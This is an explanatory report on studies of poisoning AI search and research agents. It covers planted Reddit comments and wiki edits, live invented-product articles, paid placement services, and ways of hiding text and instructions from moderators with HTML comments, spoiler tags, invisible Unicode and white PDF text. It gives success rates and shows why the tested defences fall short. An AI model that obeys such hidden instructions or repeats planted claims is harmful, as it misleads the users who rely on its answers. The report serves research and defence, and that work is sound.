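The most-cited source on Wenxin was Baijiahao, a Chinese publishing platform that supplied a fifth of its citations and where anyone with a phone number could publish 15 articles a day. Toutiao, the Chinese platform that led Doubao's citations with 13.6%, requires at least 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article over the previous month. These requirements give Doubao's users some protection from newly registered accounts on its most-cited source, while Wenxin's users have very little.

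Reddit was difficult to post on, although it received 572 citations in the study, more than YouTube or Baijiahao. An email address is enough to open an account, but posting required karma, a score that users earn mainly through other people's votes. Individual communities were also strict about deleting posts.

These ratings apply to a new user posting harmless material. Moderators would probably remove an obvious advertisement or fraud sooner than a test post, so the barrier for such content is probably higher. But Liu and colleagues used only new accounts and bought no votes, whereas they report that commercial promotion services build up an account's history before using it. For such a service, a karma requirement mainly adds delay. The researchers also didn't rate comments separately from posts, and they left out Wikipedia, ChatGPT's most-cited domain. A post that stays up on a platform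 may still not make it into an answer, which Liu and colleagues tested separately by publishing articles about things they had invented.

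## False text added to copies of pages that research agents retrieve

In a May 2026 study of deep-research agents, later revised, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested whether AI systems repeat what strangers post. They added false text only to the copies of pages that their own agents received and left the live web alone. Posting the text on a busy live page would have been a more direct test, but they considered that unethical because real people would read it too.

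In the simulated attack, an attacker runs many searches on one topic and notes which user-editable pages keep coming up. The attacker then writes a short passage that recommends a product or service and suits most questions on the topic, and posts it on one of those pages as a forum comment or a wiki edit.

### Pages that come up for many questions

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions on the same topic. To measure recurrence, they listed 199 topics on which people look for advice and had GPT-5.1 rephrase each starting question ten times. Running every question would have cost too much, so they tested 176 questions on 11 topics: cancelling Xfinity broadband, cancelling Amazon Prime, roadside assistance, antivirus software, brunch in Detroit, Mexican food near Austin, cryptocurrency, dating apps for divorced men over 50, a choice between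 two vacuum cleaners, supplements for building muscle, and supplements for losing weight. They chose such topics because official sources on them are scarce, so their results don't extend to questions with a settled factual answer.

They put the questions to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink without altering any pages, and counted the recurring pages on platforms for user-generated content:

| System | Recurring pages | Most questions on one topic that returned the same page | Topics with a recurring page |
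|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 54 | 13 | 10 of 11 |
| STORM | 163 | 16 | 11 of 11 |
| OmniThink | 40 | 11 | 10 of 11 |

Two questions is a low threshold, since the Xfinity topic alone has 33. The third column is better evidence, because it shows that a single comment could have reached the agent for a dozen or so differently worded questions. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 about cancelling Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suspect that health authorities' websites fill the results for supplements.

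STORM and OmniThink shared 23 recurring pages, so a comment on one of them could affect users of both. But all three agents got their Google results through the same service, and agents that use another search engine may share fewer pages.

The researchers could study OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products only through the citations in the products' reports. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-content platforms, and cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in answering 19 different questions. Of the 748 citations from OpenAI's product, 3 (0.4%) were to such platforms. Zhang and colleagues think that OpenAI probably filters sources by quality, though its agent may have read Reddit threads that it didn't cite. They attacked neither product, because that would have meant publishing false text. 404 Media's June 2026 article about the study, *It Is Trivially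 Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, names ChatGPT and Google's AI search as tools that people can manipulate this way, but the experiments didn't show this.

Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 460 questions about supplements. Moderators of the subreddit r/biohackers have complained of covert advertising on this subject aimed at chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The researchers collected Reddit posts whose titles asked for a decision, such as whether something is safe or worth taking, and kept those that mentioned a compound on a hand-picked list. The list was mostly experimental peptides and drugs people take in the hope of living longer. A language model then turned each post into one question, keeping the poster's doses and medical conditions.

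These questions are closer to what people ask than GPT-5.1's rephrasings. However, a question taken from a Reddit post is likely to bring up Reddit threads, perhaps including the original post, so the set favours an attacker who posts there. The study's main attack figures are for the 176 questions.

### Changing the agent's copy

Zhang and colleagues carried out the attack with a program called GeoStorm, which sits between the agent and its search service. When the search returns a page chosen as a target, GeoStorm adds the planted text to the end of the page's real text and passes both to the agent. If the search doesn't return that page, the agent receives nothing unusual. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker can add one document per target question to the collection that a RAG system searches, and leaves open whether any real deployment would allow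 this. An attacker who comments on a forum doesn't need access to that collection, but does need a search engine to return the thread.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the planted text, a paragraph recommending an invented brand. It then rewrote the paragraph to attract citations, using 80% of the topic's questions as a guide. Triedman told 404 Media that a short text is especially convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the question. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't need to know how a user will phrase a question, but the attacker in this test had seen most of the test questions. A real attacker would have to guess them, although a language model can easily produce plausible versions.

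The agents received the pages in two forms:

- **Snippets:** GeoStorm added about 13 planted words to the search engine's snippet of about 25 words. The agents normally receive Reddit threads in this form.
- **Full pages:** The researchers took whole threads from a Reddit archive, typically about 1,000 words long, and added about 130 planted words at the end.

Zhang and colleagues call placement at the end of the page conservative, since a real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment up the page, where an agent is less likely to cut it off. That is fair for the full-page test, but the snippet test favors the attacker because it assumes that the search engine would pick the planted sentence out of a long thread for its snippet.

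Both tests also assume that the comment stays up until the search engine collects it, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether moderators would remove it first. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators would find it hard to tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the company has spent 20 years detecting and removing manipulated content.

### How often the agents repeated the invented brand

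A false recommendation reaches the reader in two stages. The agent has to receive the altered page, and the model has to include the invented brand in its report:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

This equation omits a term for reports that name the brand without exposure. That term is zero here because the brands were invented and no report named one unless the agent had received the planted text. For Co-STORM with one altered page, the agent received the planted text in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those runs produced a report that named the brand. The mention rate over all runs was therefore 0.606 × 0.506, or 30.7%.

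The results for one altered page in the snippet test were:

| System | Exposure | Citation rate | Mention rate | Mention rate given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents cited the attacker's content in 38–51% of reports. That range matches the last column, which counts mentions rather than citations, and only in exposed runs. Over all runs, the agents cited the altered page in 34–61% of reports and named the invented brand in 22–37%. The mention rate over all runs is the best guide to how many users would have read the false recommendation.

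It is less clear how much of this a single comment could achieve, because Zhang and colleagues describe their choice of page in two ways. In their method, they altered the page that came up most often across the whole topic, but in their results, they chose the page that recurred most often for each question. If they chose by question, different questions on one topic could have had different altered pages, and an attacker would then have needed several comments to match these rates.

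Altering up to three pages raised the mention rate to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink. The researchers also altered every page retrieved from a subreddit, to simulate an attacker who posts throughout it. STORM's mention rate rose to 51%, and Co-STORM's hardly changed. OmniThink's fell to 20%, although its exposure rose to 86%.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, to write their reports. A newer model might be less likely to accept claims about an unfamiliar brand. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted text, and it may be unusually susceptible to text in its own style.

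### Why the three agents differed

Co-STORM stages a conversation between simulated experts and adds every snippet they retrieve to its store of findings without checking the content. It cited the altered page every time it received it, but it cites nearly everything it retrieves. In the runs without planted text, it cited 1,945 of the 2,200 addresses it had retrieved. The planted brand mostly dropped out when the model condensed the store into a report of about 550 words.

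STORM simulates researchers with three perspectives, each of whom asks three rounds of questions. It retrieved an average of 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and about 6 for OmniThink. More searching gives the altered page more chances to appear, which probably explains why STORM had the highest exposure. STORM cited the page in 72.5% of exposed runs, because not every simulated researcher used it.

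OmniThink retrieves the fewest pages and then keeps only the three closest pieces of text for each section of a report, so the planted sentence has to rank above snippets from other sources to be kept. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's lower rates to this filtering. The filter doesn't check whether a piece is true, and an attacker who knew the likely section headings could write text to match them.

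### Longer pages, different topics and shorter texts

When the search returned full pages, the planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the words returned. With up to three altered pages in each test, the mention rate given exposure for full pages was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink, which is 9 to 12 percentage points lower than for snippets. Zhang and colleagues instead compare these figures with the snippet results for one altered page, which makes the drop look smaller. In the abstract, they again call this 30–53% range a citation rate and attribute it to an attack on an entire subreddit.

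Across all runs, the full-page mention rates were 19% for Co-STORM, 31% for STORM and 18% for OmniThink. Co-STORM's rate was less than half its snippet rate, mainly because its exposure fell from 66% to 36%. The study counts exposure only when the agent also uses the page, so Co-STORM's limit of 1,000 words per turn may have cut off many of the long threads. The full-page rates are probably more realistic than the snippet rates for a system that can read whole threads, because they don't depend on which text the search engine shows.

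Even when the agent received the planted text, how often its report named the invented brand varied by topic. Reports on roadside assistance named it in 67% of Co-STORM's exposed runs and all of STORM's. For cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% and zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more sceptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown breakdown service. The coin's name, BananaCoin, may have added to that scepticism. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so some of these percentages depend on a handful of runs.

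The researchers repeated the snippet test on the Xfinity questions with the text cut to various lengths to see how short it could be. With about 8 words, Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed run but named the brand in only 15% of them. It named the brand in 72% with about 13 words and in all of them with about 21. STORM's rate rose from 43% to 67% to 89% over the same lengths. OmniThink's stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, which is consistent with its selection step being the main obstacle.

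A sentence that names a brand and gives a reason to choose it is apparently enough. The exact percentages are less dependable, because text of about 13 words on the same topic gave Co-STORM a rate of 41% in the main experiment, not 72%. Small differences between neighbouring lengths may well be due to chance.

### Defences that Zhang and colleagues tested

The researchers first tried blocking eight domains: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Medium, Instagram, TikTok, Quora and Wikipedia. This stops any attack that uses those sites, much as the blocklist in OpenAI's sample request would. To measure the side effects of blocking, they ran the 176 questions through Co-STORM again without planted text. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2.

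A language model then graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average score fell slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this captures the real loss, because they think the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would not fall when a report lacks first-hand experience, such as a diner's account of a local restaurant. Their abstract concludes that blocking makes reports worse, which is plausible, but these scores barely show it. Blocking eight domains also leaves every smaller forum and review site open to the attacker.

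A developer could instead have a language model inspect each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, though they estimate that checking only text from user-content platforms would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. Checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They did not estimate how much planted text the screening would catch.

They did test a filter that needs less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Many earlier attacks on RAG systems used automatic optimisation that produced garbled passages, which a filter can discard for their high perplexity. In a comparison of 300 altered snippets with 300 genuine ones of similar length, the altered snippets had lower perplexity on average, because a language model had written the planted text fluently. A standard filter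 would therefore tend to discard real users' comments and keep the planted ones.

Reversing the filter to treat smooth text as suspect would not help much. Given one altered and one genuine snippet, the best of the three measures tested would identify the altered one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter would also remove many legitimate comments, especially now that people use language models to write their own posts.

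Finally, they checked whether an attack leaves visible traces in the finished report. They compared each successfully attacked report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question when no text was planted. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 for Co-STORM, compared with 0.72 for pairs of clean reports on different questions from the same topic. The other two agents showed the same pattern.

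Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defender can't detect the attack by comparing outputs. Their comparison is weak, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But their conclusion is probably right, because a defender usually has no clean report to compare with, and one invented brand changes very little of a long text.

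These tests leave out changes to how an agent conducts research. In *FORGE*, Pan (2026) attacked deep-research agents with five injected documents. Pan found that the planted content moved from overt framing into the report's factual premises as the agents repeatedly summarised their findings. A defence called Root Query Anchoring reduced the attack's score from 38.5% to 18.3%, but Pan tried it on only ten questions.

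## False articles published live on platforms that AI search cites

Zhang and colleagues' emulation couldn't show whether a host would leave false text up or whether a search engine would collect it. In spring 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the whole path from publication to answer. They published articles, mostly about things they had invented, and questioned the ten consumer AI services whose citations they had counted. When an article never appeared in an answer, they couldn't tell which step had failed.

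### How markers link an answer to a post

Liu and colleagues put markers in each article so they could tell whether a false claim in an AI answer came from the articles or from elsewhere on the web. The markers were distinctive names, phrases or figures that appeared nowhere else. For example, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a supposed technique for spacecraft fuel tanks, came with an invented institute, a report number and a precise percentage. An answer that gave the same percentage had almost certainly drawn on the articles, even if it cited no source.

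Before publishing, they asked all ten services about each invented topic, and two authors judged whether any reply contained a specific fact about it. They accepted a topic only if fewer than 5% of the services gave such a reply, which with ten services meant none. For real topics they applied the same test to the markers, and they also checked ordinary web searches.

After publication, they measured the citation rate and the marker appearance rate, which corresponds to the mention rate. Perplexity cited the Cactus articles in 13 of 35 answers but scored zero for markers, so repeating a name from the question evidently didn't count as a mention.

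### The first 27 articles

For each AI service, the researchers picked the most-cited site where they could publish. Some services shared the same site, which left nine platforms: Baijiahao, WeChat's public accounts, CSDN, SMZDM, Zhihu, Sohu, Douyin, YouTube and Medium. The researchers published three articles on each platform: one about the Cactus protocol, one about an invented split keyboard, and one taking a side in a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them.

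They then put five questions per topic to every service each day for a week. Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker. These totals include days on which a service had not yet found anything, so Liu and colleagues also counted only from the day a service first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Citation rate after first citation | Mention rate after first citation |
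|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The later starting point makes the attack look stronger than it was, because it leaves out every service that never cited the topic and guarantees at least one citation on the first day counted. If the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the three topics, the citation rates across all services and days were roughly 39%, 9% and 5%.

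The researchers suggest that a new article has less influence when there is already discussion of its topic. This fits the result for junior programmers, but it doesn't explain why the invented keyboard did far worse than the protocol, since nobody had written about either. Questions about whether to buy a keyboard probably bring up pages about real ones, whereas there are no other pages about the unheard-of protocol to match a question about it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate a cause because the topics differed in several ways at once.

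Services also differed in how often they repeated markers from the pages they cited. After first citing an article about the protocol, Doubao repeated a marker in 66% of its answers on that topic, Grok in 53% and Kimi in 50%. ChatGPT cited an article in 35% of its answers and repeated a marker in 10%. DeepSeek neither cited an article nor repeated a marker on any of the three topics.

### Ten more inventions

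To test whether the Cactus result was a fluke, Liu and colleagues invented ten more things, including a snack shop, a theme park, a toy and a smart door latch. They published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three platforms that had worked best, and asked all ten services three questions per topic each day for a week.

Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker, but a single hit in a topic's 210 answers was enough to count as a success. The overall rates are more informative. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. Both rates are higher than in the first experiment, probably because all ten topics were invented and the researchers used only the strongest platforms. The 2,100 answers came from 30 questions asked many times, so they carry less information than 2,100 independent answers would.

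The test that failed involved a scented storage box. The services appear to have turned its name into a search for something else, and no answer cited the posts. DeepSeek again cited no sources.

### The same article on different hosts

These experiments used only platforms that AI search already cited often. To test whether the platform itself made a difference, Liu and colleagues wrote two articles about each of five real but little-visited travel destinations. The two articles had the same structure, length and timing but gave conflicting details, so the details in an answer would show which article it came from. The researchers published one article on a platform that the services had often cited in the earlier survey, and the other on a platform they had rarely or never cited.

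In all five pairs, the article on the preferred platform was the first to produce a citation or marker. If the host made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 32 tries. The researchers then added posts on the less favoured platform to see how many it would take to produce a citation or marker. At best, this took 20 posts. On a WordPress site that they hosted themselves, 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

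This is the most direct evidence that a planted falsehood benefits from its host's reputation, because the articles were otherwise closely, though not perfectly, matched. The paper says viewpoints were counterbalanced, but in all five pairs its appendix lists mostly attractive details for the preferred host and mostly off-putting ones for the other. A system that favours upbeat travel writing would have produced some of the same result, though that hardly explains why 40 posts went uncited.

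The test also can't show whether a preferred platform helps because crawlers visit it more often or because the search ranks it higher. The difference matters to defenders because a self-hosted site may catch up after a few weeks if the reason is more frequent crawling, whereas a ranking advantage would last.

A reputable host improves an attacker's chances, but a self-hosted page can also succeed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Germain describes claiming on his little-visited personal website to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours. Few other pages could have answered a question on that topic, and his site may have been more established with search engines than a new one.

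### More posts, and what happened after deletion

An attacker with a good host might simply post more. Liu and colleagues invented six pieces of exoskeleton equipment and published between 1 and 20 articles about each on Sohu:

| Articles on Sohu | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations across the ten services | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

With twenty times as many articles, citations rose about fivefold. The number of answers affected may have risen much less, because five questions to ten services produce only 50 answers, so some answers must have cited several of the articles. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles at any volume. Each column also covers a different invention, so differences between topics could explain some of the rise.

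The researchers left the original 27 articles online for longer and repeated their questions daily for 15 days. Doubao cited the Cactus protocol on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted everything after the measurements on day 11.

Citations fell after the deletion but did not stop. Doubao was still citing the deleted Cactus articles on days 12 to 15, the last four days of the experiment, and several other services still cited them at a low rate. Yuanbao and Doubao cited the deleted articles about the invented keyboard, although the citations before the deletion had come from Qwen. The services probably keep stored copies or refresh their indexes slowly. A moderator who removes a false post can't assume that AI search has stopped using it. Four days of observation are too few to show how long the citations continue.

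### Thirteen posts for $14

Companies sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO), which means trying to raise a client's visibility in AI answers. Liu and colleagues posed as researchers who wanted attention for a new publication and bought the cheapest option from one Chinese vendor. The publication described an imaging technique they had made up.

They paid $14 at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had put up 13 public posts: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated the invented terms, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

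The vendor posted from accounts with a history in unrelated lines of business. This is probably how it published four posts on Toutiao, where a follower requirement had blocked the researchers' own new accounts.

The researchers describe the purchase as a single case. It shows that one vendor's posts reached one AI service on a topic with no competition, but not how often such purchases succeed.

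### Tests by journalists and practitioners

China's state broadcaster CCTV commissioned a similar demonstration for its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026. According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026), an industry insider used GEO software to promote the Apollo-9, a wristband that didn't exist. Two hours after the software posted two articles, an AI model quoted them when asked about the wristband by name. The insider posted 11 more over three days, including fake expert reviews and customer testimonials. Two models then listed the wristband when he asked for a health bracelet without naming one.

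That last result goes further than most of Liu and colleagues' tests, because the models could have recommended many real bracelets instead. But the broadcaster wanted a striking demonstration, and the published accounts don't give the number of failed attempts. They also differ on the order of events. China Daily reports that two models recommended the wristband within hours of more than a dozen articles being published.

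In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) added a source that contradicted the falsehoods. He works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, including one that monitors what AI products say about a brand. He built a website for an invented maker of luxury paperweights and asked eight AI products 56 leading questions about it. He then published an official list of denials on the company's site and three false stories that contradicted the denials and each other: a blog on a site he owned, a Reddit question-and-answer session with a supposed insider, and an "investigation" on Medium. Afterward, he asked the same questions again.

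In the first round, Gemini had often treated the company as if it didn't exist, although Google had already indexed its website. In the second round, Gemini and Perplexity each repeated the planted details in nearly 40% of answers. The Medium piece was the most effective. It debunked some of the blog's obvious lies before introducing new ones, and five of the eight products relied on it over the official denials. The two versions of ChatGPT cited the denials in 84% of their answers and repeated false details in under 7%. Claude kept answering that the brand didn't exist.

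Search Engine Journal objected that the company had none of the signals of a real brand and that the planted pages gave specific answers. The official page mostly declined to give figures, so a system looking for the number of employees could find one only in the false accounts. The experiment shows that denials alone gave most of the products little protection, but not that AI search prefers Medium to an official source when both answer the question.

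Only one of these tests used a wiki. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes registering a domain for $12, posting a press release there that named him world champion of a real card game, and adding the claim to the game's Wikipedia article with his own site as the reference. Several AI models then named him as champion. The two pages seemed to confirm each other, although he had written the claim on both. Stoner asked "a few" models a single question and gives no success rate. He also didn't test the website without the Wikipedia edit, so the models could have relied on the website alone.

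Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in blogs and preprints. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that when she described the symptoms to chatbots, they first suggested allergies, conjunctivitis and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned time spent in front of screens. She intended the text to enter models' training data as well as their searches, so her result can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

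### Invented topics and real competition

Live tests measure things that researchers have to assume in an emulation. Liu and colleagues' articles passed through the real crawlers, the real ranking and whatever filters the companies apply, and appeared in answers from products that people use. The tests also revealed delays and leftover copies, which an emulation with fixed pages can't reproduce.

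Inventing a topic makes the answer traceable, but it also removes competing pages. If only the attacker has written about the Cactus protocol, a search for it can return little else of use. Most people would ask about it only if they had already come across the name. An attacker who wants customers needs to appear in answers to common questions, where their page competes with thousands of others.

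Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, provide some evidence on how much this helps the attacker. They replaced real products with fake ones in stored copies of web pages, then asked 12 models for recommendations. With one page altered, the most susceptible model recommended the fake product in 27% of cases. Altering the top three pages raised the highest rate among the models to 73.8%. Models did worse in product categories where they lacked stable prior knowledge, as they would for an invented topic.

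Liu and colleagues' articles on junior programmers are the closest to a live test on a widely covered subject. After the services first cited one of the articles, three answers repeated a marker, or about 1% of all answers on that topic. This figure may be a better estimate than the protocol's 32% of how much nine articles by unknown authors can affect answers to a well-covered question. But it comes from one topic, and a persistent attacker could write more articles or choose a narrower question. The researchers say they don't claim to be able to manipulate arbitrary answers reliably.

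Researchers can also invent the competitors, which adds competition without touching real products. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes a catalogue of fictional products in which all of a brand's products have the same specifications and nearly the same price. The test compares where differently worded descriptions of these products rank in an AI system's recommendations. This isolates the effect of the wording, but the test can't measure the advantage of a trusted host because it uses the researchers' own catalogue.

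Liu and colleagues also published whole articles from their own accounts, so their results don't cover a comment or edit on a page that already ranks well. Stoner's Wikipedia edit is the closest live test of that, but it is anecdotal evidence.

### Putting falsehoods where people can read them

Liu and colleagues tried to limit harm to anyone who came across their articles. They avoided the topics of health, finance, politics and public safety, impersonated no real person or organisation, and deleted their posts within four weeks of each phase ending. They also reported their findings to all ten AI companies, six of which acknowledged them.

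Some of the material seems to conflict with those rules. The researchers say that their travel articles avoided safety and medical claims, yet the appendix lists toxic gas at one destination and pollution above a health threshold at another. Some of these details may be true, but the researchers used them to trace answers, not "to validate travel facts". The articles on junior programmers included an invented statistic about how much of the work AI already does, which could have discouraged someone choosing a career. The GEO vendor's 13 posts were on other people's accounts, so the researchers could only ask for them to be removed.

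Other testers took greater risks. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot recommended CCTV's wristband, which supposedly measured blood sugar, to ordinary users for about a week around the broadcast. Stoner says his edit stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until he wrote about it, and that someone then removed it within minutes. Germain's joke was less dangerous, and Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT stopped repeating it after he disclosed it.

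Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients before releasing her invented disease, and she filled the preprints with warnings. One states that the whole paper is made up, and another passage thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A peer-reviewed journal article still cited the condition as an emerging diagnosis. She could delete her own posts but not that citation, and she thinks it made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

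## Text that moderators do not see and retrieval software does

Any moderator who opened Liu and colleagues' live articles could read the false claims in them. An attacker who expects moderators to look can try to hide the text from them. This can work because the software that collects a page for an AI system often receives a different version from the one people see.

### The versions of one page

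Suppose someone adds a hidden sentence about the false cancellation service to a wiki article on broadband contracts. Whether a person or a program receives that sentence depends on which version of the article they open:

- The stored source is what editors typed, including markup such as the symbols for headings and links.
- The document tree is the structure of headings, paragraphs and other elements that a browser builds from the page's HTML code. It includes elements that nobody will see.
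- The displayed page is what remains after the browser applies the styling rules, which set each element's size, colour and position and can switch it off altogether.
- The API output is what the platform sends to programs that ask for the article directly. Depending on the request, it may be source, HTML or plain text.
- The extracted text is what a program keeps after it discards the markup, usually without applying the styling rules.

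Moderators mostly work from the displayed page, while AI systems often receive API output or extracted text, which take fewer resources to produce than a rendered page. A developer who runs a browser can capture more than one version of a page. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), for example, describes loading test pages in an automated browser and saving both the full HTML and the text a visitor would see.

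The versions also differ for good reasons. Blind people use screen readers, which read a page aloud. These programs rely on written descriptions of pictures, called alternative text, which the page doesn't normally display.

### Wiki pages

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, lets editors put comments in an article's source that don't appear on the displayed page. Editors use these comments to leave each other notes, such as why a date shouldn't change. MediaWiki also accepts some CSS styling, including the rule that hides an element. A program that requests the source through the API receives both the comments and the hidden elements. A program that extracts text from the displayed page usually loses the comments but keeps the hidden elements.

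Neither method hides much from the volunteers who check recent changes. A revision comparison shows the old source beside the new, so a comment appears there like any other addition. Ordinary readers, who might have complained about the text, don't see it, but an instruction addressed to AI systems would probably look stranger in a comparison than a plausible false sentence.

Injected text is harder to notice in a template than in an article itself. A template is a wiki page whose content appears inside other pages, and editing it changes those pages without adding a revision to their histories, so someone who watches only the article could miss the change. Wikipedia restricts editing of its most widely used templates, but smaller wikis may not.

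### GitHub and Reddit

GitHub's formatting guide recommends HTML comments for hiding text from the displayed post, and many projects use them to tell people how to fill in an issue. GitHub's API returns the source of an issue by default, including any HTML comments, though a program can request HTML or plain text instead. Security researchers have built demonstrations that use this difference between the displayed text and the raw text that agents receive, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, cites earlier work on it. A maintainer can find a hidden comment by opening the post for editing. An attacker can't hide text in a GitHub issue by coloring it white, because GitHub removes such styling.

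Attackers have fewer ways to hide text on Reddit, since users can't add HTML or styling to their comments. They can still put text behind a spoiler tag, which covers it until the reader clicks. Reddit's API supplies the spoiler text in full. In a demonstration that Willison wrote about in August 2025, Brave used a spoiler tag against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Reddit also collapses some replies, such as those with low scores.

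A moderator can reveal a spoiler or a collapsed reply with one click, so these features hide text only from people who are skimming. In a long thread, Reddit's API replaces some replies with placeholders, and a program that doesn't request the rest receives less text than a reader who expands the whole thread. Editing is a bigger problem, because a user can post something harmless and change it after moderators have looked at it. Reddit can mark the comment as edited but doesn't publish the earlier wording.

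### PDFs and invisible characters

A PDF keeps the instructions for drawing a page separate from the information that lets software recover its text. Many programs will extract text even if an author has made it white, tiny or transparent, placed it beyond the edge of the page or covered it with a picture. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage for screen readers and copying. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) illustrates this with a page that displays "SAFE" while some programs extract "FRAUD".

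Document hosts seldom offer anything like a wiki's revision comparison. A moderator who suspects hidden text can paste the whole page into a plain text editor, which often exposes white or tiny text. Some authors have hidden prompts in their papers on the preprint server arXiv. The site also publishes the source files of many papers, where white text is legible.

Invisible characters can hide text without any styling. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters that control how neighbouring letters join. It also includes tag characters, which mirror the basic Latin letters, so someone can write a sentence that takes up no space on the screen. These characters can survive in the source, the API output and the extracted text. A revision comparison may mark a paragraph as changed even though both versions look the same. GitHub warns about hidden Unicode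 in files, but forum moderators usually get no such warning.

### Small tests with hidden instructions

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a test he ran alone. He published a fake council page about bin collections on a throwaway website, added six instructions for AI assistants, and asked his home-built system of AI agents about the bins. One instruction was a visible note, and the other five were hidden from people. Three of the hidden instructions reached the model as ordinary text: a block set not to display, white text on a white background, and a one-pixel element. The text extractor dropped the other two, which were in an HTML comment and a picture's alternative text.

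Saxton put the question through three routes, one of which was an agent that could write files and send email. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions they had received as untrusted, and followed none of them. None of the three received the comment, but a system that fetched the same page as raw source would have, so comments can still carry instructions.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports another very small test, with one run per assistant on each of two PDFs. Both PDFs displayed the same five-question algebra quiz and optional challenge, but one also contained hidden text, including a request for the assistant to identify itself and an ordinary sixth problem. Claude and Codex both left the identity request unanswered but solved the sixth problem, noting that it wasn't in the printed quiz. An extra algebra problem looks much more like part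 of the user's task than a request to reveal an identity does.

### Larger tests with hidden claims

A hidden claim is even less suspicious to a model than a hidden problem. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, began by putting a unique marker in each place that could hold text in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, then checked which markers ten extraction programs read. In 19 places, at least one program extracted text that the normal view doesn't show. In another 12, at least one program dropped text that people can see.

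Li then gave eight AI products files that contained no instructions. A Word report had a false security certification in hidden text. A manual gave its maximum safe pressure only in the page footer, which some extractors skip. A spreadsheet stored the value 1,000,000 but used a number format that displayed it as $1,000. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which each product adopted the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy:

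| Product | Hidden claim | Missing footer | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Of two further attacks, one targeted the order of text boxes and the other targeted parts of words. Across all the attacks, 64% of the 400 runs succeeded. Li used only a few documents per attack, so this rate is less reliable for Office files in general than for the files tested.

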